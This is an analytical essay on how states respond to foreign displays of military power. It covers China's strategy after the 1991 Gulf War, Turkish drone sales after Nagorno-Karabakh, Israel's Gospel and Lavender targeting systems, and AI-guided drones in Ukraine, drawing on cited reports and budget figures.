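In early March 1991, days after the fighting stopped, the commission ordered an army-wide study of the war and possible countermeasures. Liu Huaqing, one of its senior members, concluded that China's earlier thinking had been right but that "a new situation has occurred". Zhang Zhen, who ran the PLA's National Defense University, said the war had shown the basic characteristics of high-technology local wars. In June the party leader, Jiang Zemin, admitted that Chinese weapons lagged far behind and that some of the gaps were growing. The General Staff Department then sent the commission a report recommending new research on strategy, and in January 1992 it sent another on China's security situation.

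The commission did not adopt a new strategy that year, and Fravel attributes the delay to divisions in the party after the Tiananmen massacre of June 1989. Leaders disagreed over whether Deng Xiaoping's economic reforms had caused the protests. The PLA investigated its own officers for disloyalty and court-martialled 21 of them, while two brothers allied with Deng reshuffled its personnel and antagonised professional commanders. In the summer of 1992 Deng won the argument over reform, and that October a party congress removed the brothers from their military posts and a new commission took over.

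Senior officers met in Beijing on 4 and 5 December 1992. A working group under Zhang Wannian, the chief of the general staff, then drafted answers on whom China would fight, where, in what kind of war, and how. It finished on 31 December, and Jiang announced the new strategy on 13 January 1993. The PLA was to prepare to win local wars under high-technology conditions, with a focus on preventing Taiwan's independence.

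The new strategy combined emulation with countermeasures. Zhang Wannian wanted "fists", meaning naval, air and missile forces that could reach a crisis quickly, and "assassin's maces", advanced weapons for subduing the enemy. But the officers at the December meeting kept the older idea of defeating a better-equipped opponent with inferior weapons.

Several pieces of evidence support Fravel's view that the war caused the change. In 1993 Chinese leaders thought their regional security was the best it had ever been, so an immediate threat cannot explain what was arguably the PLA's most radical break with past practice. The PLA had also changed its strategy after an earlier foreign war. Chinese officers learned from the 1973 Arab-Israeli War how fast and destructive a Soviet tank attack might be, but the PLA adopted a new strategy only in 1980, once Deng had won the power struggle that followed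 Mao's death. Fravel relies heavily on memoirs, official biographies and leaders' collected speeches, which may make decisions look more orderly than they were, but these sources include statements from 1991 that link the war to a need for new strategy.

Such evidence is unusual. *Other People's Wars* (Alderman and Narus, 2011) reported on a conference about what the PLA had learned from foreign conflicts. The Strategic Studies Institute, the US Army research centre that co-hosted the conference, said there were only limited cases in which a lesson that PLA leaders had observed could be conclusively linked to a change they made.

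### Weapons from Russia and the official budget

Between 1990 and 2005 China ordered some 270 Su-27 and Su-30 fighters from Russia for about $10–11 billion, according to CSIS's *How Deep Are China-Russia Military Ties?*. The Gulf War gave the PLA a reason to want modern fighters, but other factors also led to the orders. China was an international pariah after Tiananmen and had few other suppliers, while Russia's arms factories needed customers after the Soviet collapse. The Arms Control Association totalled Russia's reports to the United Nations and counted 104 combat aircraft and six warships exported to China between 1992 and 2001. This was a small purchase for a force of more than two million people. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Foreign Conventional Arms Acquisitions* (November 2001) described the imports since 1990, which also included submarines and air-defence missiles,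 as "modest quantities".

The table below gives China's official defence spending, from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *8-5 Government Expenditure by Function*. The change for 1989 is measured from the 1988 total of 21.8 billion yuan in the bureau's *8-6 Government Expenditure by Category of Expenses*.

| Year | Defence spending (billion yuan) | Change on previous year | Share of government spending |
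|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 25.1 | +15% | 8.9% |
| 1990 | 29.0 | +15% | 9.4% |
| 1991 | 33.0 | +14% | 9.8% |
| 1992 | 37.8 | +14% | 10.1% |
| 1993 | 42.6 | +13% | 9.2% |
| 1994 | 55.1 | +29% | 9.5% |
| 1995 | 63.7 | +16% | 9.3% |
| 1996 | 72.0 | +13% | 9.1% |
| 1997 | 81.3 | +13% | 8.8% |
| 1998 | 93.5 | +15% | 8.7% |
| 1999 | 107.6 | +15% | 8.2% |
| 2000 | 120.8 | +12% | 7.6% |
| 2001 | 144.2 | +19% | 7.6% |
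| 2002 | 170.8 | +18% | 7.7% |

China's military spending was already growing quickly before the Gulf War. In March 1991 the finance minister announced a rise of nearly 13% to modernise the army's weapons, the second sharp increase in a row, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Spending to Rise 13% in 1991* (1991). The PLA started studying the war that same month, so its findings can hardly have shaped that budget. Two months after Jiang announced the new strategy, the government budgeted for a further 14.7% increase, or about 8.2% after inflation (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Foreign analysts had at first seen the increases as a reward to the army for crushing the Tiananmen protests.

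Consumer prices rose by about 24% in 1994, so that year's 29% jump in the defence budget is weak evidence of a delayed response to the Gulf War. According to the Hoover Institution, inflation in the mid-1990s wiped out the increases that followed Tiananmen, and sustained real growth began only after 1995. Defence's share of government spending peaked in 1992, the year before the new strategy, and then fell. If it had stayed at the 1992 level, the official defence budget for 2000 would have been about 160 billion yuan instead of 121 billion. The official figures leave out some military spending, and Western analysts generally assumed that this included foreign weapons, so the Russian purchases may be missing. Even so, the table shows no sign that the Gulf War led Beijing to put defence ahead of its other priorities.

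### Taiwan in 1996 and Belgrade in 1999

In 1995 and 1996 China fired missiles into waters near Taiwan, and in March 1996 the United States sent two aircraft carriers close to the island. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* dates the start of serious Chinese military modernisation to this crisis. Chinese leaders learned that their military could not keep American forces out of a dispute they considered internal. Afterwards China ordered eight Kilo submarines and four Sovremenny destroyers from Russia. The Strategy Bridge's *Not a "New Era"* traces some of the origins of China's aircraft carriers and "carrier killer" missiles to the crisis as well.

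The Taiwan Strait crisis explains China's choice of ships and anti-ship missiles better than the Gulf War does, because China had learned nothing comparable from Iraq about fighting a navy. But the 1993 strategy already focused on Taiwan, and orders for Russian fighters had begun well before the American carriers arrived. Official spending rose by 13% in both 1996 and 1997, slightly slower growth than in the years before. The Gulf War's display of American air power did not stop Chinese leaders from firing missiles to frighten Taiwan four years later. They may have been more cautious about invading, but the PLA lacked the means to invade anyway.

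The second crisis came in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war over Kosovo. Washington called it a mistake. Cunningham (2022) argues in *Strategic Substitution* that the bombing led China to seek leverage through what she calls information-age weapons: cyberattacks, anti-satellite weapons, and precise conventional missiles. China could threaten to escalate with these without using nuclear weapons first, and could build them faster than it could match American conventional forces.

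In *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*, Cunningham says the decision came about after Jiang told the PLA to search urgently for more leverage, and small groups of officers studied the Kosovo war and sent him their recommendations. Her theory is that Chinese leaders look for new weapons of this kind after a crisis exposes a lack of leverage, and otherwise carry out the plans they already have. The theory fits the missile programme less well, because by January 1996 the PLA had already finalised a five-year plan to invest heavily in conventional missiles. By then China had carried out its first missile tests near Taiwan, but the American carriers had not yet arrived.

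Kosovo is hard to use as a test because, in the same war, China saw precise American bombing and the United States bombed a Chinese embassy. The budget increases of 19% in 2001 and 18% in 2002 followed both events. Cunningham's account of Jiang's orders suggests that the embassy bombing created the urgency, while the PLA's studies of the campaign influenced its choice of weapons. Kosovo also had a more encouraging lesson for weaker armies. Fravel notes that simple measures such as camouflaging tanks made precision weapons less effective.

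### The Soviet Union had the theory but not the money

Soviet officers had less reason than Chinese officers to be surprised by the Gulf War. In the early 1980s Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, had argued that accurate long-range conventional weapons could become nearly as effective as small nuclear ones. Soviet theorists wrote of the "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors find a target, computers process the data and a missile attacks within minutes. They expected this to cause a "military-technical revolution". American analysts borrowed the idea and later renamed it the "revolution in military affairs".

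In 1991 the United States used an early version of such a system against an army with largely Soviet equipment. The Soviet defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, and the chief of the General Staff, Vladimir Lobov, had long supported modernising the armed forces for wars of this kind, but the Soviet Union collapsed within a year of the ceasefire. Russia inherited the theory and an arms industry that its government could no longer afford to keep busy. China could therefore buy modern Russian fighters and warships that Moscow could not order in quantity for itself. Russia began a thorough reform of its forces only in late 2008, after it had performed poorly in its war with Georgia and received several years of high oil revenue.

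Seeing a successful weapon was not enough to cause rearmament. Russian officers understood the Gulf War display at least as well as Chinese officers did, yet Russia was not among the first to respond. China could act because its economy was growing and its leaders had settled their quarrel by the end of 1992.

### Iraq in 2003 and the joint commands

American and British forces invaded Iraq in March 2003 and reached Baghdad in three weeks. Chinese officers studied this campaign too. In June 2004 Jiang told the PLA to prepare for local wars under "informationized" conditions, meaning wars in which information technology is used in every part of an operation. Fravel considers this a minor revision of the 1993 strategy and sees the Kosovo and Iraq wars as key factors behind it. The PLA now emphasised "integrated joint operations", in which the army, navy and air force fight under closely connected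 command.

Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, goes further and credits the Iraq War with the 2015–16 reform, which replaced China's seven military regions with five joint theatre commands. The war probably did strengthen the case for joint command, but it can't explain why the reform took more than twelve years. The PLA started drafting new combat regulations in 2004 and never issued them. In December 2013 Xi Jinping, by then China's leader, said the PLA had explored joint command but had not fundamentally solved the problems with it. Fravel finds no major shift in warfare between 2004 and 2014 that would have required another new strategy. He thinks the party adjusted its strategy in 2014 mainly to justify a reorganisation it already wanted.

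### Nagorno-Karabakh and the drone buyers

Foreign governments responded much faster to Azerbaijan's drones in 2020. Azerbaijan and Armenia fought from 27 September to 10 November over Nagorno-Karabakh, an Armenian-populated region within Azerbaijan's internationally recognised borders. Azerbaijan flew the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish drone that can stay up for about a day, film the ground and drop small laser-guided munitions. It also used the Harop, an Israeli one-way attack drone that circles until it dives onto a target or an active radar. To find Armenia's air defences, Azerbaijan sent out old An-2 biplanes without pilots as bait. Any crew that switched on its radar or fired at a biplane gave away its position.

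Azerbaijan's defence ministry published drone footage throughout the war and played it on large screens in Baku. Oryx, a blog that counts only losses visible in photographs or video, had listed 185 Armenian T-72 tanks, 182 artillery pieces and 26 surface-to-air missile systems by about the time of the ceasefire. These totals include captured equipment.

The war between Armenia and Azerbaijan was good evidence that drones could destroy a poorly protected army in the open, but much weaker evidence about an opponent with modern, connected air defences. Many of Armenia's air defences were Soviet systems designed to shoot down larger and faster aircraft. Azerbaijan also had more money and more troops, and its infantry fought their way into the decisive town, Shusha, in fog that hampered the drones. The war showed even less about AI, since human operators flew the TB2 drones and chose their targets.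 Some commentators still concluded that the tank was finished, or that a small country could now buy a cheap air force and win with it. The footage encouraged these conclusions because a TB2 films its own strikes, while an artillery crew usually has no recording of what its shell hit, so viewers saw far more drone strikes than anything else.

The TB2 nevertheless sold well. In May 2021 Poland ordered 24, becoming the first NATO member apart from Turkey to buy it. Morocco, Turkmenistan and Kyrgyzstan also acquired it that year. The war was not the only reason for the drone's sales, because Qatar and Ukraine had bought it earlier and Turkey had already used it in Syria and Libya. Most of the new buyers had no quarrel with Azerbaijan or Turkey, so the footage served more as an advertisement than as a threat. Poland's main concern was Russia, whose air defences were far stronger than Armenia's.

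### How long the responses took

| Display | Later change | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Arab-Israeli War, October 1973 | New Chinese strategy, September 1980 | 7 years |
| Gulf War, ended February 1991 | New Chinese strategy, January 1993 | Nearly 2 years |
| Gulf War | New PLA training programme, December 1995 | Nearly 5 years |
| Gulf War | New PLA rules for joint operations, January 1999 | Nearly 8 years |
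| Invasion of Iraq, March 2003 | Revised Chinese strategy, June 2004 | 15 months |
| Invasion of Iraq | Joint theatre commands, announced November 2015 | More than 12 years |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, ended November 2020 | Polish order for TB2s, May 2021 | 6 months |

These intervals suggest where to look for a response and how soon, but they do not prove that each display caused the change beside it. The connection is weakest for the theatre commands. Internal studies can begin within days, as they did in Beijing in March 1991. A new strategy takes longer because leaders have to agree on it, and political conflict can delay it by years. Changes to training and command come later still because they threaten existing jobs and habits. In 1997 and 2003 China announced cuts that together removed 700,000 soldiers, mostly from the ground forces, which had dominated the PLA.

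Budgets did not follow this order. China's was already rising when the Gulf War began, while Russia's officers waited many years for money to act on ideas they had held since before the war. An analyst who looked only at total spending would have missed China's change in strategy in 1993, and would probably have misread the inflated 1994 budget as a result of that change.

Poland could act in six months because it was buying a finished product. But a purchase may be weak evidence of what a force can do. Ten years after the Gulf War, the Congressional Research Service found that poor maintenance, inadequate pilot training, outdated air doctrine and rigid command still limited the PLA's use of its modern foreign weapons.

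## Was Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza meant as a signal?

Outsiders know Israel's targeting software mainly from what Israeli officers have said about it, because it leaves no footage like the strike video from Azerbaijan's drones. Some officers spoke in authorised briefings and others in unauthorised interviews. The briefings came first, and in them officers said the software found targets quickly and accurately. Officers who gave interviews later confirmed the speed but also described known errors, cursory checks and a great many civilian deaths. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) then began to describe the same software as a modest aid to analysts.

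Two of the investigations below came from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and Local Call, its Hebrew-language sister.

| Date | What became public | Kind of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Military briefings on a first "AI war" in Gaza | Official publicity |
| Later in 2021 | A company commander's account of drone swarms in that war | Official publicity |
| 2023, before October | A retired chief of staff's interview and an intelligence officer's lecture on target-finding software | Publicity, though not formal statements |
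| 2 November 2023 | IDF statement on the Gospel system | Official publicity |
| Late November 2023 | +972 and Local Call on Gospel | Unwanted exposure |
| April 2024 | +972 and Local Call on Lavender | Unwanted exposure |
| June 2024 | IDF account and legal defence of both systems | Official reply to exposure |
| December 2024 | Washington Post on how the systems developed | Unwanted exposure |

### Whom the publicity addressed

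In May 2021 Israel fought for 11 days against Hamas, the Palestinian armed group that governed Gaza. Within a week of the ceasefire, a senior intelligence officer said that AI had for the first time been "a key component and power multiplier". CUFI's *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war* (2021) reposted the Jerusalem Post article that carried the claim. *How the IDF Rewired the Battlefield for the First AI War* (Ahronheim, 2025) reports that a former senior officer called the war that began in October 2023 the first AI war.

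The swarm story came from an officer known as Major "M.", who commanded a secret company of the Paratroopers Brigade. TurDef's *Israel Uses AI-Controlled Drone Swarms in Combat* treats his interview with Walla News, an Israeli site, as formal acknowledgement by the IDF. He said the unit had used AI, but that does not establish how far the drones coordinated with one another. UAS Vision reports that he regarded Gaza as a trial run for fighting Hezbollah, the stronger, Iranian-backed force in Lebanon, and said his unit was "already looking northward". This remark is the closest the publicity comes to a message for a rival.

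Much of the rest suited audiences at home. During the 2021 war, the IDF's publicity unit secretly used fake social media accounts to show Israelis footage of its strikes, according to a Haaretz report cited in +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*. American supporters also heard about the IDF's use of AI. Blaise Misztal, of a Washington institute that promotes US-Israeli security cooperation, received an IDF briefing that year. He told the Washington Post, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that all the senior commanders "wanted to talk about was 'the world's first AI war'".

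A foreign analyst would have had trouble seeing from outside what difference the software made in 2021. Israel attacked about 1,500 targets in 11 days that year, or 136 a day. In 2012, without the new software, it had attacked about as many in eight days, or 188 a day. The reported benefit was in finding new targets. Aviv Kochavi, chief of staff until early 2023, said in an interview that analysts had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. This mattered because, as intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, the air force had run out of militarily useful targets after ten days in 2021. Faster target production was easier to see in 2023, when Israel attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. But Israel had also widened its definition of a target, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

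The IDF's statement of 2 November 2023 said Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, and came with dramatic music and a video of exploding buildings. The IDF also supplied strike footage for Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, which described a directorate producing some 150 targets a day. Foreign governments could see all this, but the IDF had just suffered the worst surprise in its history and needed to reassure Israelis. An intelligence source told +972 that senior officers wanted to give the public an image of victory to "salvage their reputation".

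### How Gospel and Lavender reportedly worked

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, identifies places as possible targets. According to the Washington Post, it draws on a shared database of intercepted communications, satellite images and social media posts. Hundreds of algorithms search this material for patterns. One learned to recognise a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. The software then proposes the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, launcher or other military site. An analyst reviews the proposal and, if the analyst approves it, a senior officer adds it to a "target bank". A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Separate programs estimate how many civilians are nearby, partly by counting phones.

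Lavender is a program that marks people as potential targets. The fullest account of it is a +972 and Local Call investigation, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers and reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *'Lavender'* (2024). Engineers trained the program on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned their typical behaviour, searched for it in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Officers set the rating above which a man became a potential target, and lowered it when they ran short of targets. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people.

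An officer then checked the result, which for suspected junior militants often meant spending about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and sent an alert when one entered his family's home. Staff estimated how many civilians the strike would kill and chose a weapon, usually an unguided bomb for a junior target. Two sources said that in the first weeks the IDF allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

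The error rate comes from a manual check of several hundred people Lavender had marked, which found that about 90% had some affiliation with Hamas. If that rate held for all 37,000, about 3,700 had no affiliation. The true number may have been higher, because a lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers labelled as Hamas operatives. The figure doesn't give a death toll, because Israel did not bomb everyone on the list.

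The accounts conflict in places. The six officers said that the IDF approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. The Washington Post's sources said vetting took from three minutes to five hours. They also said that the IDF had cut the required human-derived evidence from two pieces to one, and that some poorly trained soldiers skipped corroboration. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, called it unlikely that even the IDF had a system as sophisticated and autonomous as reports on Gospel described.

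Rivals nevertheless had reason to take the leaks seriously. Describing military technology without government approval is a crime in Israel, so the officers risked prosecution by talking. Some criticized the war, but others defended the software, including one who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

In 2021, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, published some of the most useful details in an English-language book under a pen name. The book explained how to build a "target machine" and gave examples of behaviour that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. By Green and Long's reasoning, a state should hide such details because people who know them can change their habits.

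### The cost of exposure

The leaks brought legal and political trouble. In April 2024 UN special rapporteurs condemned Israel's use of both systems, according to the OECD's *UN Experts Condemn Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Attacks* (2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools, found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that they could lead Israeli forces to break the rules on distinguishing civilians from military targets. In its genocide case against Israel in The Hague, South Africa also questions whether software made crucial bombing decisions. Some of the officers said American pressure had helped end the mass production of junior targets, while one thought the main reason was to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah.

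Israel defends its use of AI targeting by pointing to its procedures. In an account last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that a human analyst must independently examine each suggestion the AI tools make, an authorised officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide on each strike after weighing the expected civilian harm. The IDF also says that the tools help analysts find relevant intelligence and reduce errors in a war against an enemy that hides among civilians.

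The written rules and the officers' testimony could both be accurate if soldiers neglected the rules in the first weeks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests they might have done so because of pressure to approve many targets, fatigue, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output. This does not resolve the dispute over what Lavender is. The IDF told the Guardian that it was "simply a database" and that the army used no AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. But in 2023 an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's AI centre, had lectured at Tel Aviv University on software that found people who resembled known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold. He did not call the software Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial.

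The IDF had also changed its account of Gospel. In November 2023 it advertised "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", but by June 2024 it insisted that its tools could not generate targets on their own. The earlier claim was more impressive to a military rival, but it had become a legal liability. Later publicity put more emphasis on sharing information. In Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, the commander of an IDF digital unit praised systems that gave headquarters, pilots and soldiers the same data.

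### Why the 2021 publicity did not deter Hamas

Whatever Hamas thought of Israel's software, it was not enough to prevent the attack of 7 October 2023, less than two and a half years after the "first AI war". The Hamas-led attackers killed around 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostages. Israel counted more than 2,500 rockets that day, nearly four times the previous record of 670, set in the 2021 war (Fortune, 2023).

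Deterring Hamas may have been impossible, however skilled Israel was. Hamas already knew that Israel could devastate Gaza, because Israel had bombed it heavily in 2008, 2012, 2014 and 2021. An attacker that places little value on peace will also attack with a lower chance of winning. In the earlier worked example, an attacker that valued peace at 20 held back once its estimated chance of winning fell from 0.60 to 0.40. If it valued peace at only 5, it would still attack at 0.40, since 100 × 0.40 − 30 is 10, which is more than 5. The publicity could therefore have lowered Hamas's estimate of its chances without deterring it.

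Before October 2023, the publicity appeared to have worked. Hamas stayed out of short fights between Israel and Islamic Jihad in August 2022 and May 2023, and many Israeli officials concluded that it was deterred. Minutes of Hamas leadership meetings, which Israeli soldiers later captured, suggest that the leaders were avoiding small clashes while they prepared a large attack.

The AI publicity may have had its strongest effect on the IDF itself. Two former senior commanders told the Washington Post that the focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas's October 2023 attack took Israel by surprise. By then, 60% of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier, and the unit had cut Arabic specialists. An experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plans for crossing the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.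 Ynetnews adds that the IDF believed its 2021 air campaign had destroyed Hamas's tunnels, but Hamas had repaired those that were hit and was using them again. Military Intelligence had never rehearsed a full-scale war against Hamas.

These accounts make overconfidence plausible, although former commanders who disliked Sariel's reforms had reason to blame them. The accounts don't show that Hamas planned around Israel's faith in software. Hamas could have benefited from that faith without knowing about it.

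### What buyers could buy

Israeli arms companies have long advertised their products as "combat-proven", and critics object that they are proven on Palestinians. *AI, Sacred Violence, and War*, a book hostile to Israel's conduct, argues that Israel perfected Gospel and Lavender in a "Palestinian Laboratory". According to the London Review of Books, Eyal Zamir, then director-general of the defence ministry, boasted in May 2023 that Israel was close to becoming an "AI superpower". His ministry also promotes arms exports, so foreign buyers were a natural audience.

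The ministry reported export contracts worth about $14.8 billion for 2024, the first full year of the war, up from about $13 billion in 2023 and a little over $11 billion in 2021. Missiles, rockets and air defences made up nearly half of the 2024 total, and European customers accounted for more than half. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had given those customers an urgent reason to buy air defences, and Israel's had performed well against Iranian missiles in April 2024. The growth is therefore a poor measure of demand for targeting software.

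Gospel would also be hard to sell. Unit 8200's leaders considered hiring firms such as Palantir but decided to build their own software, which depends on years of Israeli surveillance of one small territory. The publicity could still help companies founded by the unit's veterans, because customers may trust engineers who worked on a famous system. These sales would be difficult to identify in the export totals.

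### Hezbollah, Iran and Turkey

Hezbollah had the most obvious reason to respond, since Israel had prepared some of its new data systems for a war in Lebanon. In February 2024 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, urged fighters and their families to get rid of their mobile phones. He was asking for better communications discipline, but phone tracking was an old danger, and he spoke two months before the Lavender investigation appeared. According to the London Review of Books, members of Hamas's military wing had also thrown away their phones by the first weeks of the Gaza war.

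Israel sabotaged thousands of Hezbollah's pagers, which exploded in September 2024, killing twelve people and injuring more than two thousand. The London Review of Books interprets that operation as a deliberate message about Israeli power and contrasts it with the AI tools, which Israel did not always advertise.

There is little evidence that Gospel or Lavender changed what Hezbollah, Iran or Turkey bought. Turkey approved a layered air-defence network called Steel Dome in August 2024, as its relations with Israel worsened, but the network is meant to stop aircraft, missiles and drones, and includes weapons that Turkey was developing before the Gaza war. The clearest responses were changes in how people communicated, which cost little and would hardly show up in a defence budget. In June 2025 Iran told officials and their bodyguards to stop using networked devices, but Israel was killing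 its commanders at home at the time, which explains the order better than anything Iran had learned from Gaza.

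## What has the war in Ukraine shown, and who meant to show it?

Ukraine routinely publishes figures about its military software, whereas outsiders learned about Israel's targeting software from a handful of briefings and a series of leaks. Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in June 2026, nearly twice the January total, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. Delta is the digital map on which Ukrainian forces share drone video, enemy positions and the results of attacks. This total is good evidence about drones, but only some of those drones use AI.

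### What the AI does

Avengers, a program that runs inside the live-video part of Delta, scans drone video for Russian equipment and soldiers. *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes an underground command post where the screens put green frames around Russian equipment, blue ones around Ukrainian forces, and orange ones where friend and foe were hard to tell apart. When a red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, a duty officer logged the coordinates.

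In 2024 the ministry announced that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week (*12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*). It is unclear whether a truck filmed by two drones counted once or twice. By August 2026 the ministry was using a different measure, reporting that the system processed more than 100,000 video streams a month and detected 70% of the enemy targets in them (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*). The two figures can't be converted into each other. The 70% also leaves out false alarms, and a program can always raise its detection rate by accepting more false alarms. Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day, or over two million a month. If the ministry counts streams the same way in both figures, Avengers analyses about one in twenty.

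Terminal guidance has spread because jamming made ordinary FPV drones unreliable. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology accelerator, warned some years ago that a shrinking share of drones was hitting its targets (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine drones AI swarms*). A Slovak volunteer who flew FPVs in eastern Ukraine until early 2025 left "a bit disillusioned" for the same reason. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI guidance became widespread in FPVs in 2025. In 2026 it reached the fixed-wing drones that attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front.

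The onboard program can lock on to a target from as far as two kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that distance in 72 seconds, during which it doesn't need a radio link. But if jamming cuts the link before the operator has picked a target, the drone has nothing to lock on to.

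The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack (*Smart weapons*, September 2026). But its announcement about training data describes a drone that enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts on its "mission logic". In that case the human has chosen the area and the kind of target, but not the particular vehicle.

Russia has probably gone further. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the V2U drone is likely the first fully autonomous weapon Russia has used in combat. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but no parts for a link to an operator. In August 2026 investigators recovered an Nvidia processor from the wreckage of a Russian drone that had reportedly chosen its own target and killed three people. They could read the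 object-recognition code because it was unencrypted, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026).

### Few swarms, and millions of piloted drones

Neither army uses true swarms on a large scale. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) explains that Russia sends hundreds of attack drones and decoys at once, generally along routes set before launch. There is no public evidence that the drones divide up targets in flight. Ukraine has software that coordinates drones, but only in groups of three, eight or perhaps 25.

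The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes some of that software and reports more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, a figure that does not show how many drones flew on each mission. Swarmer listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in March 2026, so it has a strong interest in sounding advanced, but its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, acknowledged that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine*). One summary of a Wall Street Journal report, *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, calls swarms a battlefield staple. However, the officer it quotes belonged to a unit that had used the software more than 100 times, while Ukrainian troops now record over 6,600 drone strikes every day.

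A more modest technique lets one person manage several drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. They take off one after another, and the operator takes manual control for the final minutes. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) reports that this doubled one battalion's cargo deliveries within a month. The technique saves labour, but the drones do not redistribute tasks among themselves.

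Cheap drones with human pilots have done most of the damage. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, attribute 75–85% of casualties in the front-line zone to drones and estimate that Ukraine built four million uncrewed systems in 2025 and would build five to six million in 2026. CSIS's *Lessons from the Ukraine Conflict* cites a NATO estimate that drones accounted for more than 65% of the Russian tanks Ukraine had destroyed. That paper draws on interviews from March 2025, when AI guidance was only starting to spread, so people must have steered nearly all of those attacks. The share that AI guides today is unknown, but the ministry wants computer vision on every front-line drone, which implies that many still lack it.

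### Why Ukraine publishes so much

The Russian army knows from experience when drones hit its soldiers, so it learns little from footage and statistics. Much of this material suits other audiences better. Some of it is for Ukrainian troops, since a bonus scheme uses the strike counts to reward the most effective units.

Allies are a more important audience. In March 2026 Ukraine gave them access to battlefield data for training drone software (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*). The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, presented it as an exchange in which partners get data from a modern war and Ukraine gets better autonomous weapons sooner (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine Unveils AI Platform for Training Unmanned Systems with Real-World Battlefield Data*). Britain signed up in August (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning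 technology*). According to Janes, one of the first joint projects is on low-power AI chips for drones. A separate programme, Test in Ukraine, lets foreign companies try their products in combat conditions and get feedback from soldiers (Odessa Journal).

Ukraine also needs its allies' money. In June 2026 a deputy defence minister said Ukrainian factories could make 20 million drones a year if allies paid for them. The European Union was finalising a €90 billion loan at the time, with €6 billion earmarked for drones. Evidence that Ukrainian drones work is the best argument for such funding, and it has reached people who influence budgets. In May the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, praised Delta to a Senate committee, according to Baryshnikov's *Враг на ладони*, a Russian-language report by Radio Liberty. In November Ukrainian troops shared their drone experience with four NATO allies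 in a US-led exercise (Terajima, 2026, *Ukrainian troops share battlefield drone expertise with 4 NATO allies*).

Companies also seek publicity to win sales. The Ukrainian firm SkyFall flew its interceptor drone at the 2026 Berlin air show (*Development of interceptor drones*), and Saudi Arabia has discussed buying Ukrainian interceptors to stop Iranian-designed drones. Export sales also help the war effort, because they can keep production lines busy when the Ukrainian government cannot afford to buy everything they could make.

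The case that Ukraine shows its weapons mainly to coerce Russia is weaker. Ukraine does want to make Russia stop fighting, and its long-range drones hit refineries, arms factories and tankers to raise the cost of the war. But the damage puts pressure on Russia whether or not anyone publishes footage of it. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that Ukraine's progress with drones has made a settlement more likely while Vladimir Putin refuses to negotiate. In its offers to allies, by contrast, Ukraine says whom it is addressing and asks for something in return.

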